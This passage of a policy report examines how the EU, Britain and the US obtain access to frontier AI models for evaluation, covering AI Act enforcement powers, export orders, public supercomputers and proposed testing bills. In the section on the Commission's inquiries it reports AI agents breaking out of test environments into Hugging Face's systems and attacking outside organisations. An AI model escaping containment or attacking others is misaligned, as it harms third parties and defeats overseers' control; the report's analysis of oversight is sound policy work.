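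Article 101 lets the Commission enforce these requests by fining a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to give access for an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the text in force does not contain that lower maximum.

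Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The maximum for Anthropic is rising quickly with its revenue. Even if its revenue stayed at the March 2026 level for the rest of the year, 3 per cent of its 2026 turnover would be about $800 million, at least three times the figure for 2025.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have more time to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mythos, GPT-5.5 and their successors all came out after August 2025.

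### How much access the Commission can demand

The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Under it, the Commission can request access to a model's weights, the machines that host it, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If employees use a helpful-only version or can read the full chain of thought, the Commission's testers could ask for the same. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has gone too far, but the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

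The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that it can't study the testers' questions. America's nuclear specialists got that privacy by running Claude in a top-secret cloud. The European arrangement is less secure because the testers have to trust the company to turn the logs off, and it would hardly be enough for classified questions.

In each access decision, the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and throughput (how much text the model processes in a given time), so the law can make up for a shortage of public chips. To finish the trillion-token evaluation described earlier in one week, a model would have to process about 1.7 million tokens per second. The Commission could demand that capacity from the developer if the evaluation needed it, and the regulation doesn't mention payment. The EU would need large machines of its own only if it wanted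 to run the weights itself.

The regulation sets no maximum length for an evaluation, unlike the American scheme, which has a 30-day limit. A European tester could in principle complete a 19-day run like Epoch AI's and then repeat it.

Finding suitable outside experts may be harder. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many groups that know how to test frontier models learned to do so by working with developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but a provider can object to an appointment.

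In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The people available to test models

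The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave those figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people.

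AISI has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't have to enforce a law. The AI Office also reads providers' reports, handles complaints and supervises some AI products. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

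The Office is buying some of the expertise it lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The tender is worth about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. If none of it went to salaries, it would pay for 12 of the trillion-token evaluations at Claude Opus 4.5's prices.

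The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot, which includes SecureBio, a specialist in biological threats, and SaferAI. The consortium will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American. The Commission concedes in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

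The AI Office also receives results from tests it didn't commission. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, requires providers to use qualified outside evaluators and to send any available reports to the Office. Meta has not signed, and Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

The Commission wants more of this testing to happen in Europe. It plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity that should be operational in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The evaluators would assess models for providers and support the AI Office's work, but would not certify that a model complies with the Act.

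### The models the EU has received

Most of the EU's known access has gone to ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. ENISA can give the Commission technical advice, but Article 92 gives it no power of its own to demand access to a model.

| Model | Recipient | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | AI Office | OpenAI planned to offer access in May |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ENISA | Access before September |
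| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA | Offer of a Mythos model in late May or June, testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | None known | ENISA had no access in September |

*OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported OpenAI's plan on 11 May. That day, a Commission spokesperson said it was not yet clear whether ENISA, the AI Office or the Office's parent department would get the access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the AI Office later tested either model. The Office may have tested models privately, but there is no published result to compare with AISI's.

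Getting access to a Mythos model took much longer. Anthropic announced the first one in April. Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA to have access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, the privacy association IAPP reported.

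Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May. In June the two sides were still discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The June export order followed, and Mythos 5 at first became available again only to American organisations. There is no published account of Anthropic refusing ENISA outright, so the order and the unfinished negotiations together seem to explain the delay.

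ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reported the Commission's confirmation on 10 September. ENISA may use the model only for defensive work, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were on.

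ENISA got the model through an agreement that Anthropic had offered before the AI Act's new powers began, so The Next Web gives the Act too much credit when it calls this access one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create. The coming powers may have sped up the talks, but the Commission hasn't said whether they did. Britain got Mythos Preview in April without any such law. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to AISI before its release, while ENISA had it about a week after the release.

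Access for defence also differs from access for evaluation. A defender uses a model to find and repair flaws in European software, while an evaluator needs reduced safeguards to find out how much damage the model could help an attacker do. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, but according to the Commission's action plan, it is not for testing whether models comply with the AI Act.

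### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

So far the Commission has relied on requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported use of the new powers, in which the Commission asked selected developers about security, safety and copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

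Two incidents that summer raised more specific questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

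In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about how they contained and tested their models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Even if it opens proceedings, a fine could be a long way off. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first case under the EU's law on online platforms within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine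 in the first year.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two relevant exemptions. One exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and the other exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The companies could argue that their agents were in this second kind of testing.

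The second exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. The companies had meant to keep these tests closed, but the tests reached Hugging Face's servers. A court would have to decide whether an accident turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The Commission's argument may be stronger if the models involved were already on sale or in ordinary use inside the company at the time, because the exemption for earlier testing would no longer apply. Bloomberg's sources also think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly. Providers of the most capable models must assess the risk of losing control of them, and a test in which an agent escaped is useful evidence about that risk even if the test was exempt.

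If the exemption means the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the Commission probably can't use Article 92 to demand access to them. The EU would then depend on developers' goodwill and on outside evaluations under the code of practice for tests that could still delay a launch, much as Britain depends on its agreements.

### If Washington forbids a developer to comply

A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubts whether the Act applied to Mythos when Anthropic was not offering it there. The Act can apply if people in the EU use a system's output, but CMS thinks it is unclear whether that includes someone using a model from abroad to hack a European company. The same question applies to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for American organisations.

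The Commission's power is therefore strongest over models on general sale, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Anyone can already test these through a public API, but the AI Office could use Article 92 to obtain the weights or a version with fewer safeguards.

An American prohibition would be harder to overcome. If the Commission had been able to demand access to Fable 5 while the June export order was in force, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law. A copy of the model on European servers would have raised the same legal problem as a copy in Britain.

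The AI Act states no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Anthropic could have argued that it had no real choice, and the Commission could have answered that the company still knowingly withheld the model. The Commission would also have had to consider whether a fine was proportionate. Whatever the courts decided, a fine would not have given European testers access to the model. Ordering Anthropic to withdraw the model would have been pointless, since the company had already switched it off for everyone.

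European law could be more useful against informal pressure. In September the White House only asked developers to delay giving models to AISI. A company asked to do the same with the EU could reply that European law required it to give access, at least once the model was on sale there. The European market has about 450 million people, which gives companies a reason to take that obligation seriously.

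But the United States could retaliate. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission would have to decide whether testing a particular model was worth a trade dispute, so its power is less dependable than Article 92's wording suggests.

The Commission intends to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including what to do if a provider or a foreign government cuts them off. It may also buy access jointly with member states. The action plan behind this guidance has no legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The guidance will not place new duties on providers either.

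### Institutes without a power to compel

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada followed that November. None of the three institutes can order a developer to hand over a model. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, lets its science ministry investigate companies, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to share an unreleased model. The institutes have to rely on agreements, public APIs and open-weight models.

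They can share the work through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI coordinates. Its members also include the EU and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it made up answers. In 2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities.

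These exercises have mainly improved testing methods. The institutes found that small differences in how they set up a test could change its result, which matters when comparing scores from two countries. A small institute can also learn from tests it could not have designed alone. But joint testing doesn't give every member access to a closed model, because the developer still decides who may use it. In The Next Web's account of the Mythos 5.1 dispute, Keegan McBride's argument raises the further difficulty that officials in Washington may see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

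The EU could help the other members by sharing what it learns through its legal powers. Christoph thinks regulators elsewhere could build on European findings if the Commission presents them in a usable form. Secrecy rules will limit how much the Commission can pass on, since experts who test a model for it must protect the developer's confidential information. Japan or Canada might therefore receive a better testing method or a warning about a risk without seeing the evidence behind it.

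## Public computing programmes and proposals for evaluation capacity

The United States, Britain and the European Union are all planning AI machines much larger than Isambard-AI, some of them several times the size of El Capitan. Nearly all of the new capacity will go to science and industry. Only Britain has publicly promised a share to a testing body, and it hasn't said how large that share will be. Most proposals to give governments their own testing capacity are separate from these plans and have come from legislators, academics and think tanks.

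### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission depends heavily on companies. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A wider consortium followed in May, and by July it had more than 340 members, 157 of them companies, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The government had by then committed over $5 billion and chosen 278 projects. By October it had chosen 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

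Microsoft has pledged $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years. At the rental prices used earlier, those credits would pay for 24 to 36 of the trillion-token evaluations, but Microsoft offered them for scientific work.

The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge, the home of Frontier. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it uses AMD chips for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. NNSA (2026) plans two machines at Los Alamos: Mission, for classified weapons work, and Vision, for unclassified research. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

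Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has the largest plan. In July it asked companies and universities how they might help build a centre with about 100,000 graphics processors, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). Nvidia has agreed to supply chips, and Argonne expects private investors to provide at least $6 billion over the first 18 months. In October 2025 Nvidia had already announced a machine for Argonne with 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, so this may be the same project at a later stage.

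At 16-bit precision, a Blackwell chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and a Rubin chip about four times as fast. Argonne's centre would therefore have the equivalent of 230,000 to 400,000 H100s, five to nine times as many as El Capitan. But if private investors pay for most of the centre, they may also own it or control much of its computing time. It would then resemble a private cluster on government land more than a public machine like Frontier.

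The department has not announced any share of these machines for CAISI or for testing frontier models. The national challenges that Burt lists include detecting biological threats and designing weapons faster, but not evaluating AI. A testing programme would also have to compete for money with the department's other science. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

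American academics have a separate programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024, in which agencies and companies donate computing time, data and access to models. The task force that designed the full version in 2023 put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSF launched a centre in September 2026 to widen researchers' access. The NSF also paid for Horizon, at the University of Texas, which *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) calls the country's most powerful academic supercomputer. Its builders planned for about 4,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents.

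NAIRR's first call for projects favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, including methods of testing it. That helps university researchers develop evaluations, but it doesn't entitle a government tester to a thousand chips in the week a new model arrives.

### Britain's twentyfold expansion

Britain plans to make its AI Research Resource (AIRR) 20 times as large by 2030. The resource began with £250 million and two machines, Isambard-AI and the much smaller Dawn in Cambridge. The government has since pledged more than £1 billion for the expansion. Universities, companies and public bodies will share the new machines, as they do the current ones.

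Twenty times the original capacity would be about 110,000 to 126,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, depending on whether Dawn counts. Reaching that for £1 billion would mean paying about £9,000 per H100-equivalent, less than a quarter of the rate the government paid for Isambard-AI. That is ambitious but possible, since the US government paid a slightly higher rate for El Capitan.

The target is much easier to reach if it is measured by advertised speed. The government advertises Isambard-AI at 21 exaFLOP/s, so a twentyfold increase would be 420 exaFLOP/s. Nvidia advertises its Rubin chip at 50,000 teraFLOP/s for 4-bit arithmetic, so 8,400 of them would be enough. At 16 bits, those chips would match only about 34,000 H100s. Testers therefore need to know which precision the government is using before they rely on the promised increase.

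The consultants' 2026 evaluation of AIRR was very positive. Salmon reports that they called the speed of construction "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion study estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. Users who get free access to a supercomputer have an obvious reason to praise it, and an estimate of economic returns doesn't measure what the government gains from being able to test a model.

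A third study, by the consultants Technopolis, estimates that Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also reports that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current demand. These figures are inconsistent if they all measure hours, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion, and Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million a year running continuously. The 15 per cent may instead describe users' answers to a survey. Even if the forecast is far too high, an expanded AIRR would be crowded, since it would supply about a billion hours a year.

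This makes AISI's "dedicated track" more important than the total size of the resource. With 1 per cent of the expanded AIRR, AISI could run the trillion-token evaluation in about three weeks, compared with 14 months on 1 per cent of Isambard-AI. However, the computing that evaluations need may be growing 3.5- to 6-fold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion would cover only about two years of growth, and the government's deadline for delivering it is 2030.

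### LUMI-AI and the gigafactories

The European Union is paying for two sizes of AI machine. The 19 smaller ones, called AI factories, are mostly attached to public supercomputers. LUMI-AI in Kajaani, Finland, is one of the newest. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reports that the French company Bull will build it for €387.8 million with AMD's MI430X chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, will pay half, and the consortium hosting the machine will pay the rest. EuroHPC's director named start-ups and smaller companies as the main beneficiaries of the AI factories.

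LUMI-AI's budget would buy between 13,000 and 33,000 H100-equivalents at the unit prices xAI paid for Colossus and the US government paid for El Capitan. The true figure could be higher, because newer chips cost less for the same speed. But AMD designed the MI430X for 64-bit simulation as well as AI, and the 64-bit hardware takes up part of each chip.

The larger machines are AI gigafactories, for which EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) sets out the terms. Up to four projects can each get €500 million from the EU, and up to three larger ones can each get €1 billion. Member states will match those sums, which brings public funding to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion.

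The call sets the gigafactories' minimum sizes relative to Europe's most powerful AI factory, presumably JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 superchips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. The four smaller gigafactories must start with at least as many advanced chips as JUPITER and grow to at least three times as many, or about 72,000. The three larger ones must reach at least four times JUPITER's number, or about 96,000. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that every site would have at least 100,000 chips, but the official terms require only the three larger sites to come close to that.

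Industry will own and run the AI gigafactories. EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy time on them as anchor customers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The intended users include researchers, businesses and public bodies, so the AI Office could qualify. However, the published terms don't reserve any time for testing frontier models.

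Much of the money is still uncertain. Stan notes that only about €1 billion is committed, which matches the EU's share of the first phase. Most of the rest would come from the EU budget that begins in 2028. The Commission has moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributes the extension to a lack of offers, though bidders often bid in the last days before a deadline. At least one group came forward in November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two smaller companies plan a joint bid for the Nordic and Baltic region.

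The table compares the plans with Meta's Prometheus, which had 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. The gigafactory figures are for one completed site with Blackwell or Rubin chips.

| Machine | Owner or operator | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Share of Prometheus | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | University of Texas | 9,000 | 1% | $457 million, with buildings | Early users since November 2026 |
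| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC and partners | 13,000–33,000 | 2–4% | €387.8 million | Builder chosen by September 2026 |
| Expanded AIRR | British public bodies | 110,000–126,000 | 14–17% | Over £1 billion | Due by 2030 |
| Smaller gigafactory | Industry consortium | 165,000–290,000 | 22–38% | Up to €1 billion public | Selection early 2027 |
| Larger gigafactory | Industry consortium | 220,000–380,000 | 29–51% | Up to €2 billion public | Selection early 2027 |
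| Argonne centre | Not settled | 230,000–400,000 | 30–53% | At least $6 billion private | Consultation in July 2026 |

Epoch AI measured Prometheus at 8-bit precision. Measuring at 16 bits instead would make little difference for Blackwell chips, but Rubin chips would count for about half as much.

Private clusters will also have grown by the time the gigafactories open. Gigafactories must begin operating within 18 months of selection, which means by about mid-2028. If the size of the largest private cluster kept doubling every seven to nine months, it would reach 5 to 9 million H100-equivalents by then. That growth may well slow, but a completed gigafactory would probably still be a small fraction of the size of the largest private cluster.

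A larger gigafactory could repeat the leading training run projected for mid-2026 in about five to eleven months at 40 per cent utilisation. Public money covers only a third of the programme's planned cost, and if public bodies got the same share of the computing time, the run would take one to three years. The gigafactories could make Europe a capable producer of models a few years behind the frontier, but they would not let the AI Office replicate an American model while it was still new.

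All these machines also depend on American chips. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The call for gigafactories excludes Chinese companies but admits those from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026). The US government, which can stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, could also stop Nvidia from shipping to them. Chips already delivered keep working, however. Isambard-AI ran normally during the June export order while Fable 5 was unavailable, so dependence on American chips threatens a country's ability to build new machines more than its use of existing ones.

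### Computing reserved for testers

The simplest proposal is to give testing bodies a guaranteed share of the machines that governments are already buying. Britain has accepted this in principle. In the United States, the secure cluster that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants for CAISI is still a recommendation.

A tester would need about 3,300 H100s to finish the trillion-token evaluation within a week. At Isambard-AI's cost, a cluster of that size would cost roughly £180 million over five or six years, which would take about half of AISI's budget each year. Buying the right to interrupt other users on a shared machine would be much cheaper. The main drawback is that those researchers' work might stop for a week without much notice, probably several times a year.

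Any machine bought for testing will also become outdated. A government could guard against this by reserving an amount of work instead of a number of chips. For example, an operator could promise AISI enough capacity to test any new model within a week, and would then have to add newer chips as the tests grew. Old chips still have some use for running smaller models and repeating earlier tests on a fixed set-up.

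Reserved computing would improve evaluation and red-teaming of open-weight models, whose weights testers can already get. It wouldn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 or give CAISI more staff.

### Weights in government facilities

Some proposals would put a copy of a closed model on a government-controlled machine. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommended this for Britain in an August white paper, summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They think it is unrealistic for Britain to build its own frontier model, and recommend running frontier models locally instead, as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They were mainly concerned with power companies and other critical infrastructure, but AISI could also use a copy held in Britain.

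This would allow the deepest evaluation and red-teaming, though testers would still need the developer's help to understand the training data and the finished product. The white paper's summary gives no cost. Since Isambard-AI is already large enough to run such a model, most of the extra money would go on security.

Security is also why developers might refuse. Every additional copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and the developer has little control over guards and staff at someone else's site. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that no one could yet reliably protect them from the most capable states.

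But developers can't be certain of protecting their own copies against such states, so the government's security should be compared with theirs. OpenAI has already trusted Los Alamos with a model. A government could also hold the weights only for the few weeks of a test, on machines with no outside connection, and delete them afterwards under the developer's supervision. That would reduce the risk, but it would leave the government without a copy if it later lost access. A country that wants protection against that as well has to store the model permanently and convince the developer that the storage is safe.

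A British facility would also need Washington's agreement to the transfer, and without it might never receive a model to guard.

### Bills that would compel testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying such a model and, on request, hand over its code, weights, architecture and training data. The department would offer classified tests and red-teaming by people as skilled as serious attackers.

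A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum would be $365 million, or about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026. This American minimum is a smaller share than the EU's maximum of 3 per cent.

The bill would restore both evaluation and red-teaming, and it would do more than any other American proposal to end the shortage of access. The department has the machines and secure buildings to use what it received. It would still need people who know how to test AI, and they would work for the same department that promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

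On 4 December 2026, Transformer described three newer proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, so the government would no longer have to ask for a test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

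Evaluators inside a company could use its machines and unreleased models, so they wouldn't need a public supercomputer or a copy of the weights elsewhere. They could also follow a model during training, which pre-release tests don't allow. Transformer reports that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and evaluators would be well placed to check whether a company kept to them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

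Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day might come to share the company's view of its risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at American nuclear power plants, so it moves them to a new site after at most seven years. A shorter limit might suit AI because there are few leading developers and inspectors could easily take jobs with them. Keeping test questions secret would also be difficult, since the company would own the computers they ran on.

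The draft would also make the government's shortage of experts worse at first. CAISI has a few dozen people, and placing several evaluators at each leading developer would occupy a large share of them. Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres could ease that shortage. Her article for the Federation of American Scientists names MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. She considers the extra cost manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts. The centres would improve the quality of evaluations but would have no power to make developers provide a model. The proposal dates from October 2026, and the government has not adopted it.

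NIST has started to address another part of the know-how problem. In July it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can't train models on questions they have never seen, so the scores should be more reliable than those from public benchmarks. The platform will need new questions regularly, particularly if developers can see the questions while their models answer them.

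### Guarantees between governments

American laws would do little to help Britain, because a model that the US government can test may still be unavailable in Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. No government has announced such a guarantee. They also want Britain to add the loss of access to frontier AI to its national risk register and address it in public contracts. The University of Surrey describes their paper as a preprint open to comment.

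A useful guarantee would have to address what went wrong in June and September. It could exempt named testing bodies from any export order on AI models, and let AISI begin its tests while the Americans were still running theirs. The general exception in American export rules for some deliveries to allied governments could be a starting point. In return, Britain could offer its test results, along with security standards that American officials could inspect.

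This would protect evaluation and red-teaming and require almost no new hardware. AISI would still depend on the developer for computing and for the depth of access. A future American president could also break or withdraw from the agreement, though withdrawing from a signed agreement takes more explanation than a quiet request to two companies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that access could also end for commercial reasons, because some developers depend on huge amounts of investment. An agreement between governments would not preserve access if a company ran out of money.

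The two authors also doubt that open-weight models are a safe fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both Britain's main supply of models and its alternative. This risk is smaller for AISI than for a hospital or a bank, since a ban on Chinese models could easily exempt people who test them.

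They compare unexplained restrictions on AI to the risk that the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal. That risk led Europe to pay for its own satellites, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. They warn the countries that lead in AI that allies who can't rely on access to the technology will spend a great deal to duplicate it.

### Reporting rules and shared laboratories

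The duplication has already begun, and several medium-sized countries could end up with machines that are each too small to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Britain would be better protected by spending on basic infrastructure security than by training an advanced model. Most recorded cyber attacks exploited weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Their argument applies much more to duplication than to testing. The cluster of 3,300 chips would cost less than 1 per cent of the €30 billion planned for gigafactories, so Britain and the EU could each have one without much waste.

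The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a shared laboratory called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and estimates it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Member countries would jointly pay for computing power and hire researchers to build safe and capable models. It is the only proposal in this section that aims to restore replication. No group of governments has agreed to build it, and the gigafactories now have a similar budget for a different purpose.

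The laboratory's computers would face the same competition as any other public machine. On the trends described above, if it took three years to build, it would open well behind the leading companies. It would also need to hire people who can earn far more at those companies, and members would have to agree on who could use a dangerous result. A smaller version that only tested models would avoid most of these problems. Members of the existing international network of institutes could share one secure facility, so a developer would have one site to inspect instead of ten. But a developer might hesitate to send a model to a facility with staff from many countries, and an American export order could still stop the delivery.

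Governments could also learn more about private clusters without building anything, by requiring reports on the largest machines, as Pilz and colleagues proposed. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, had included such a rule for clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Among the leading machines listed in the dataset, only Colossus was above that threshold by March 2025, with twice the required performance. El Capitan had less than half.

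Testers can use reports of this kind to see when a company could train a much larger model, and so have staff and chips ready in time. The reports don't enable a government to replicate, evaluate or red-team anything. Reporting takes companies little work, since they already know the size of their own machines. They have a commercial interest in keeping that size secret, which the government could respect by not publishing individual figures.

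### Whether access matters more than hardware

The events of 2026 support the view that governments should prioritise access rights over hardware. More chips would not have prevented AISI's interruptions, and the EU can require a developer to provide processing speed instead of buying it. A testing law or an agreement between governments costs far less than a supercomputer, and a government that has a supercomputer but no access to private models can test only the models that others choose to publish.

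Rights can't replace hardware entirely. Testers still need chips that they control for private work, for training experimental models and for running open-weight ones.

Testers need little of the planned hardware, so the choice is less stark than the sums for new machines suggest. The 3,300 chips needed for a one-week evaluation are about 3 per cent of the number Britain has promised for 2030, and less than 2 per cent of the number in one completed large gigafactory. Britain could reserve that many chips in AISI's dedicated track now, and EuroHPC could do the same for the AI Office when it signs contracts with the winning consortia in 2027. Either step would be harder once universities and companies depended on the computing time.
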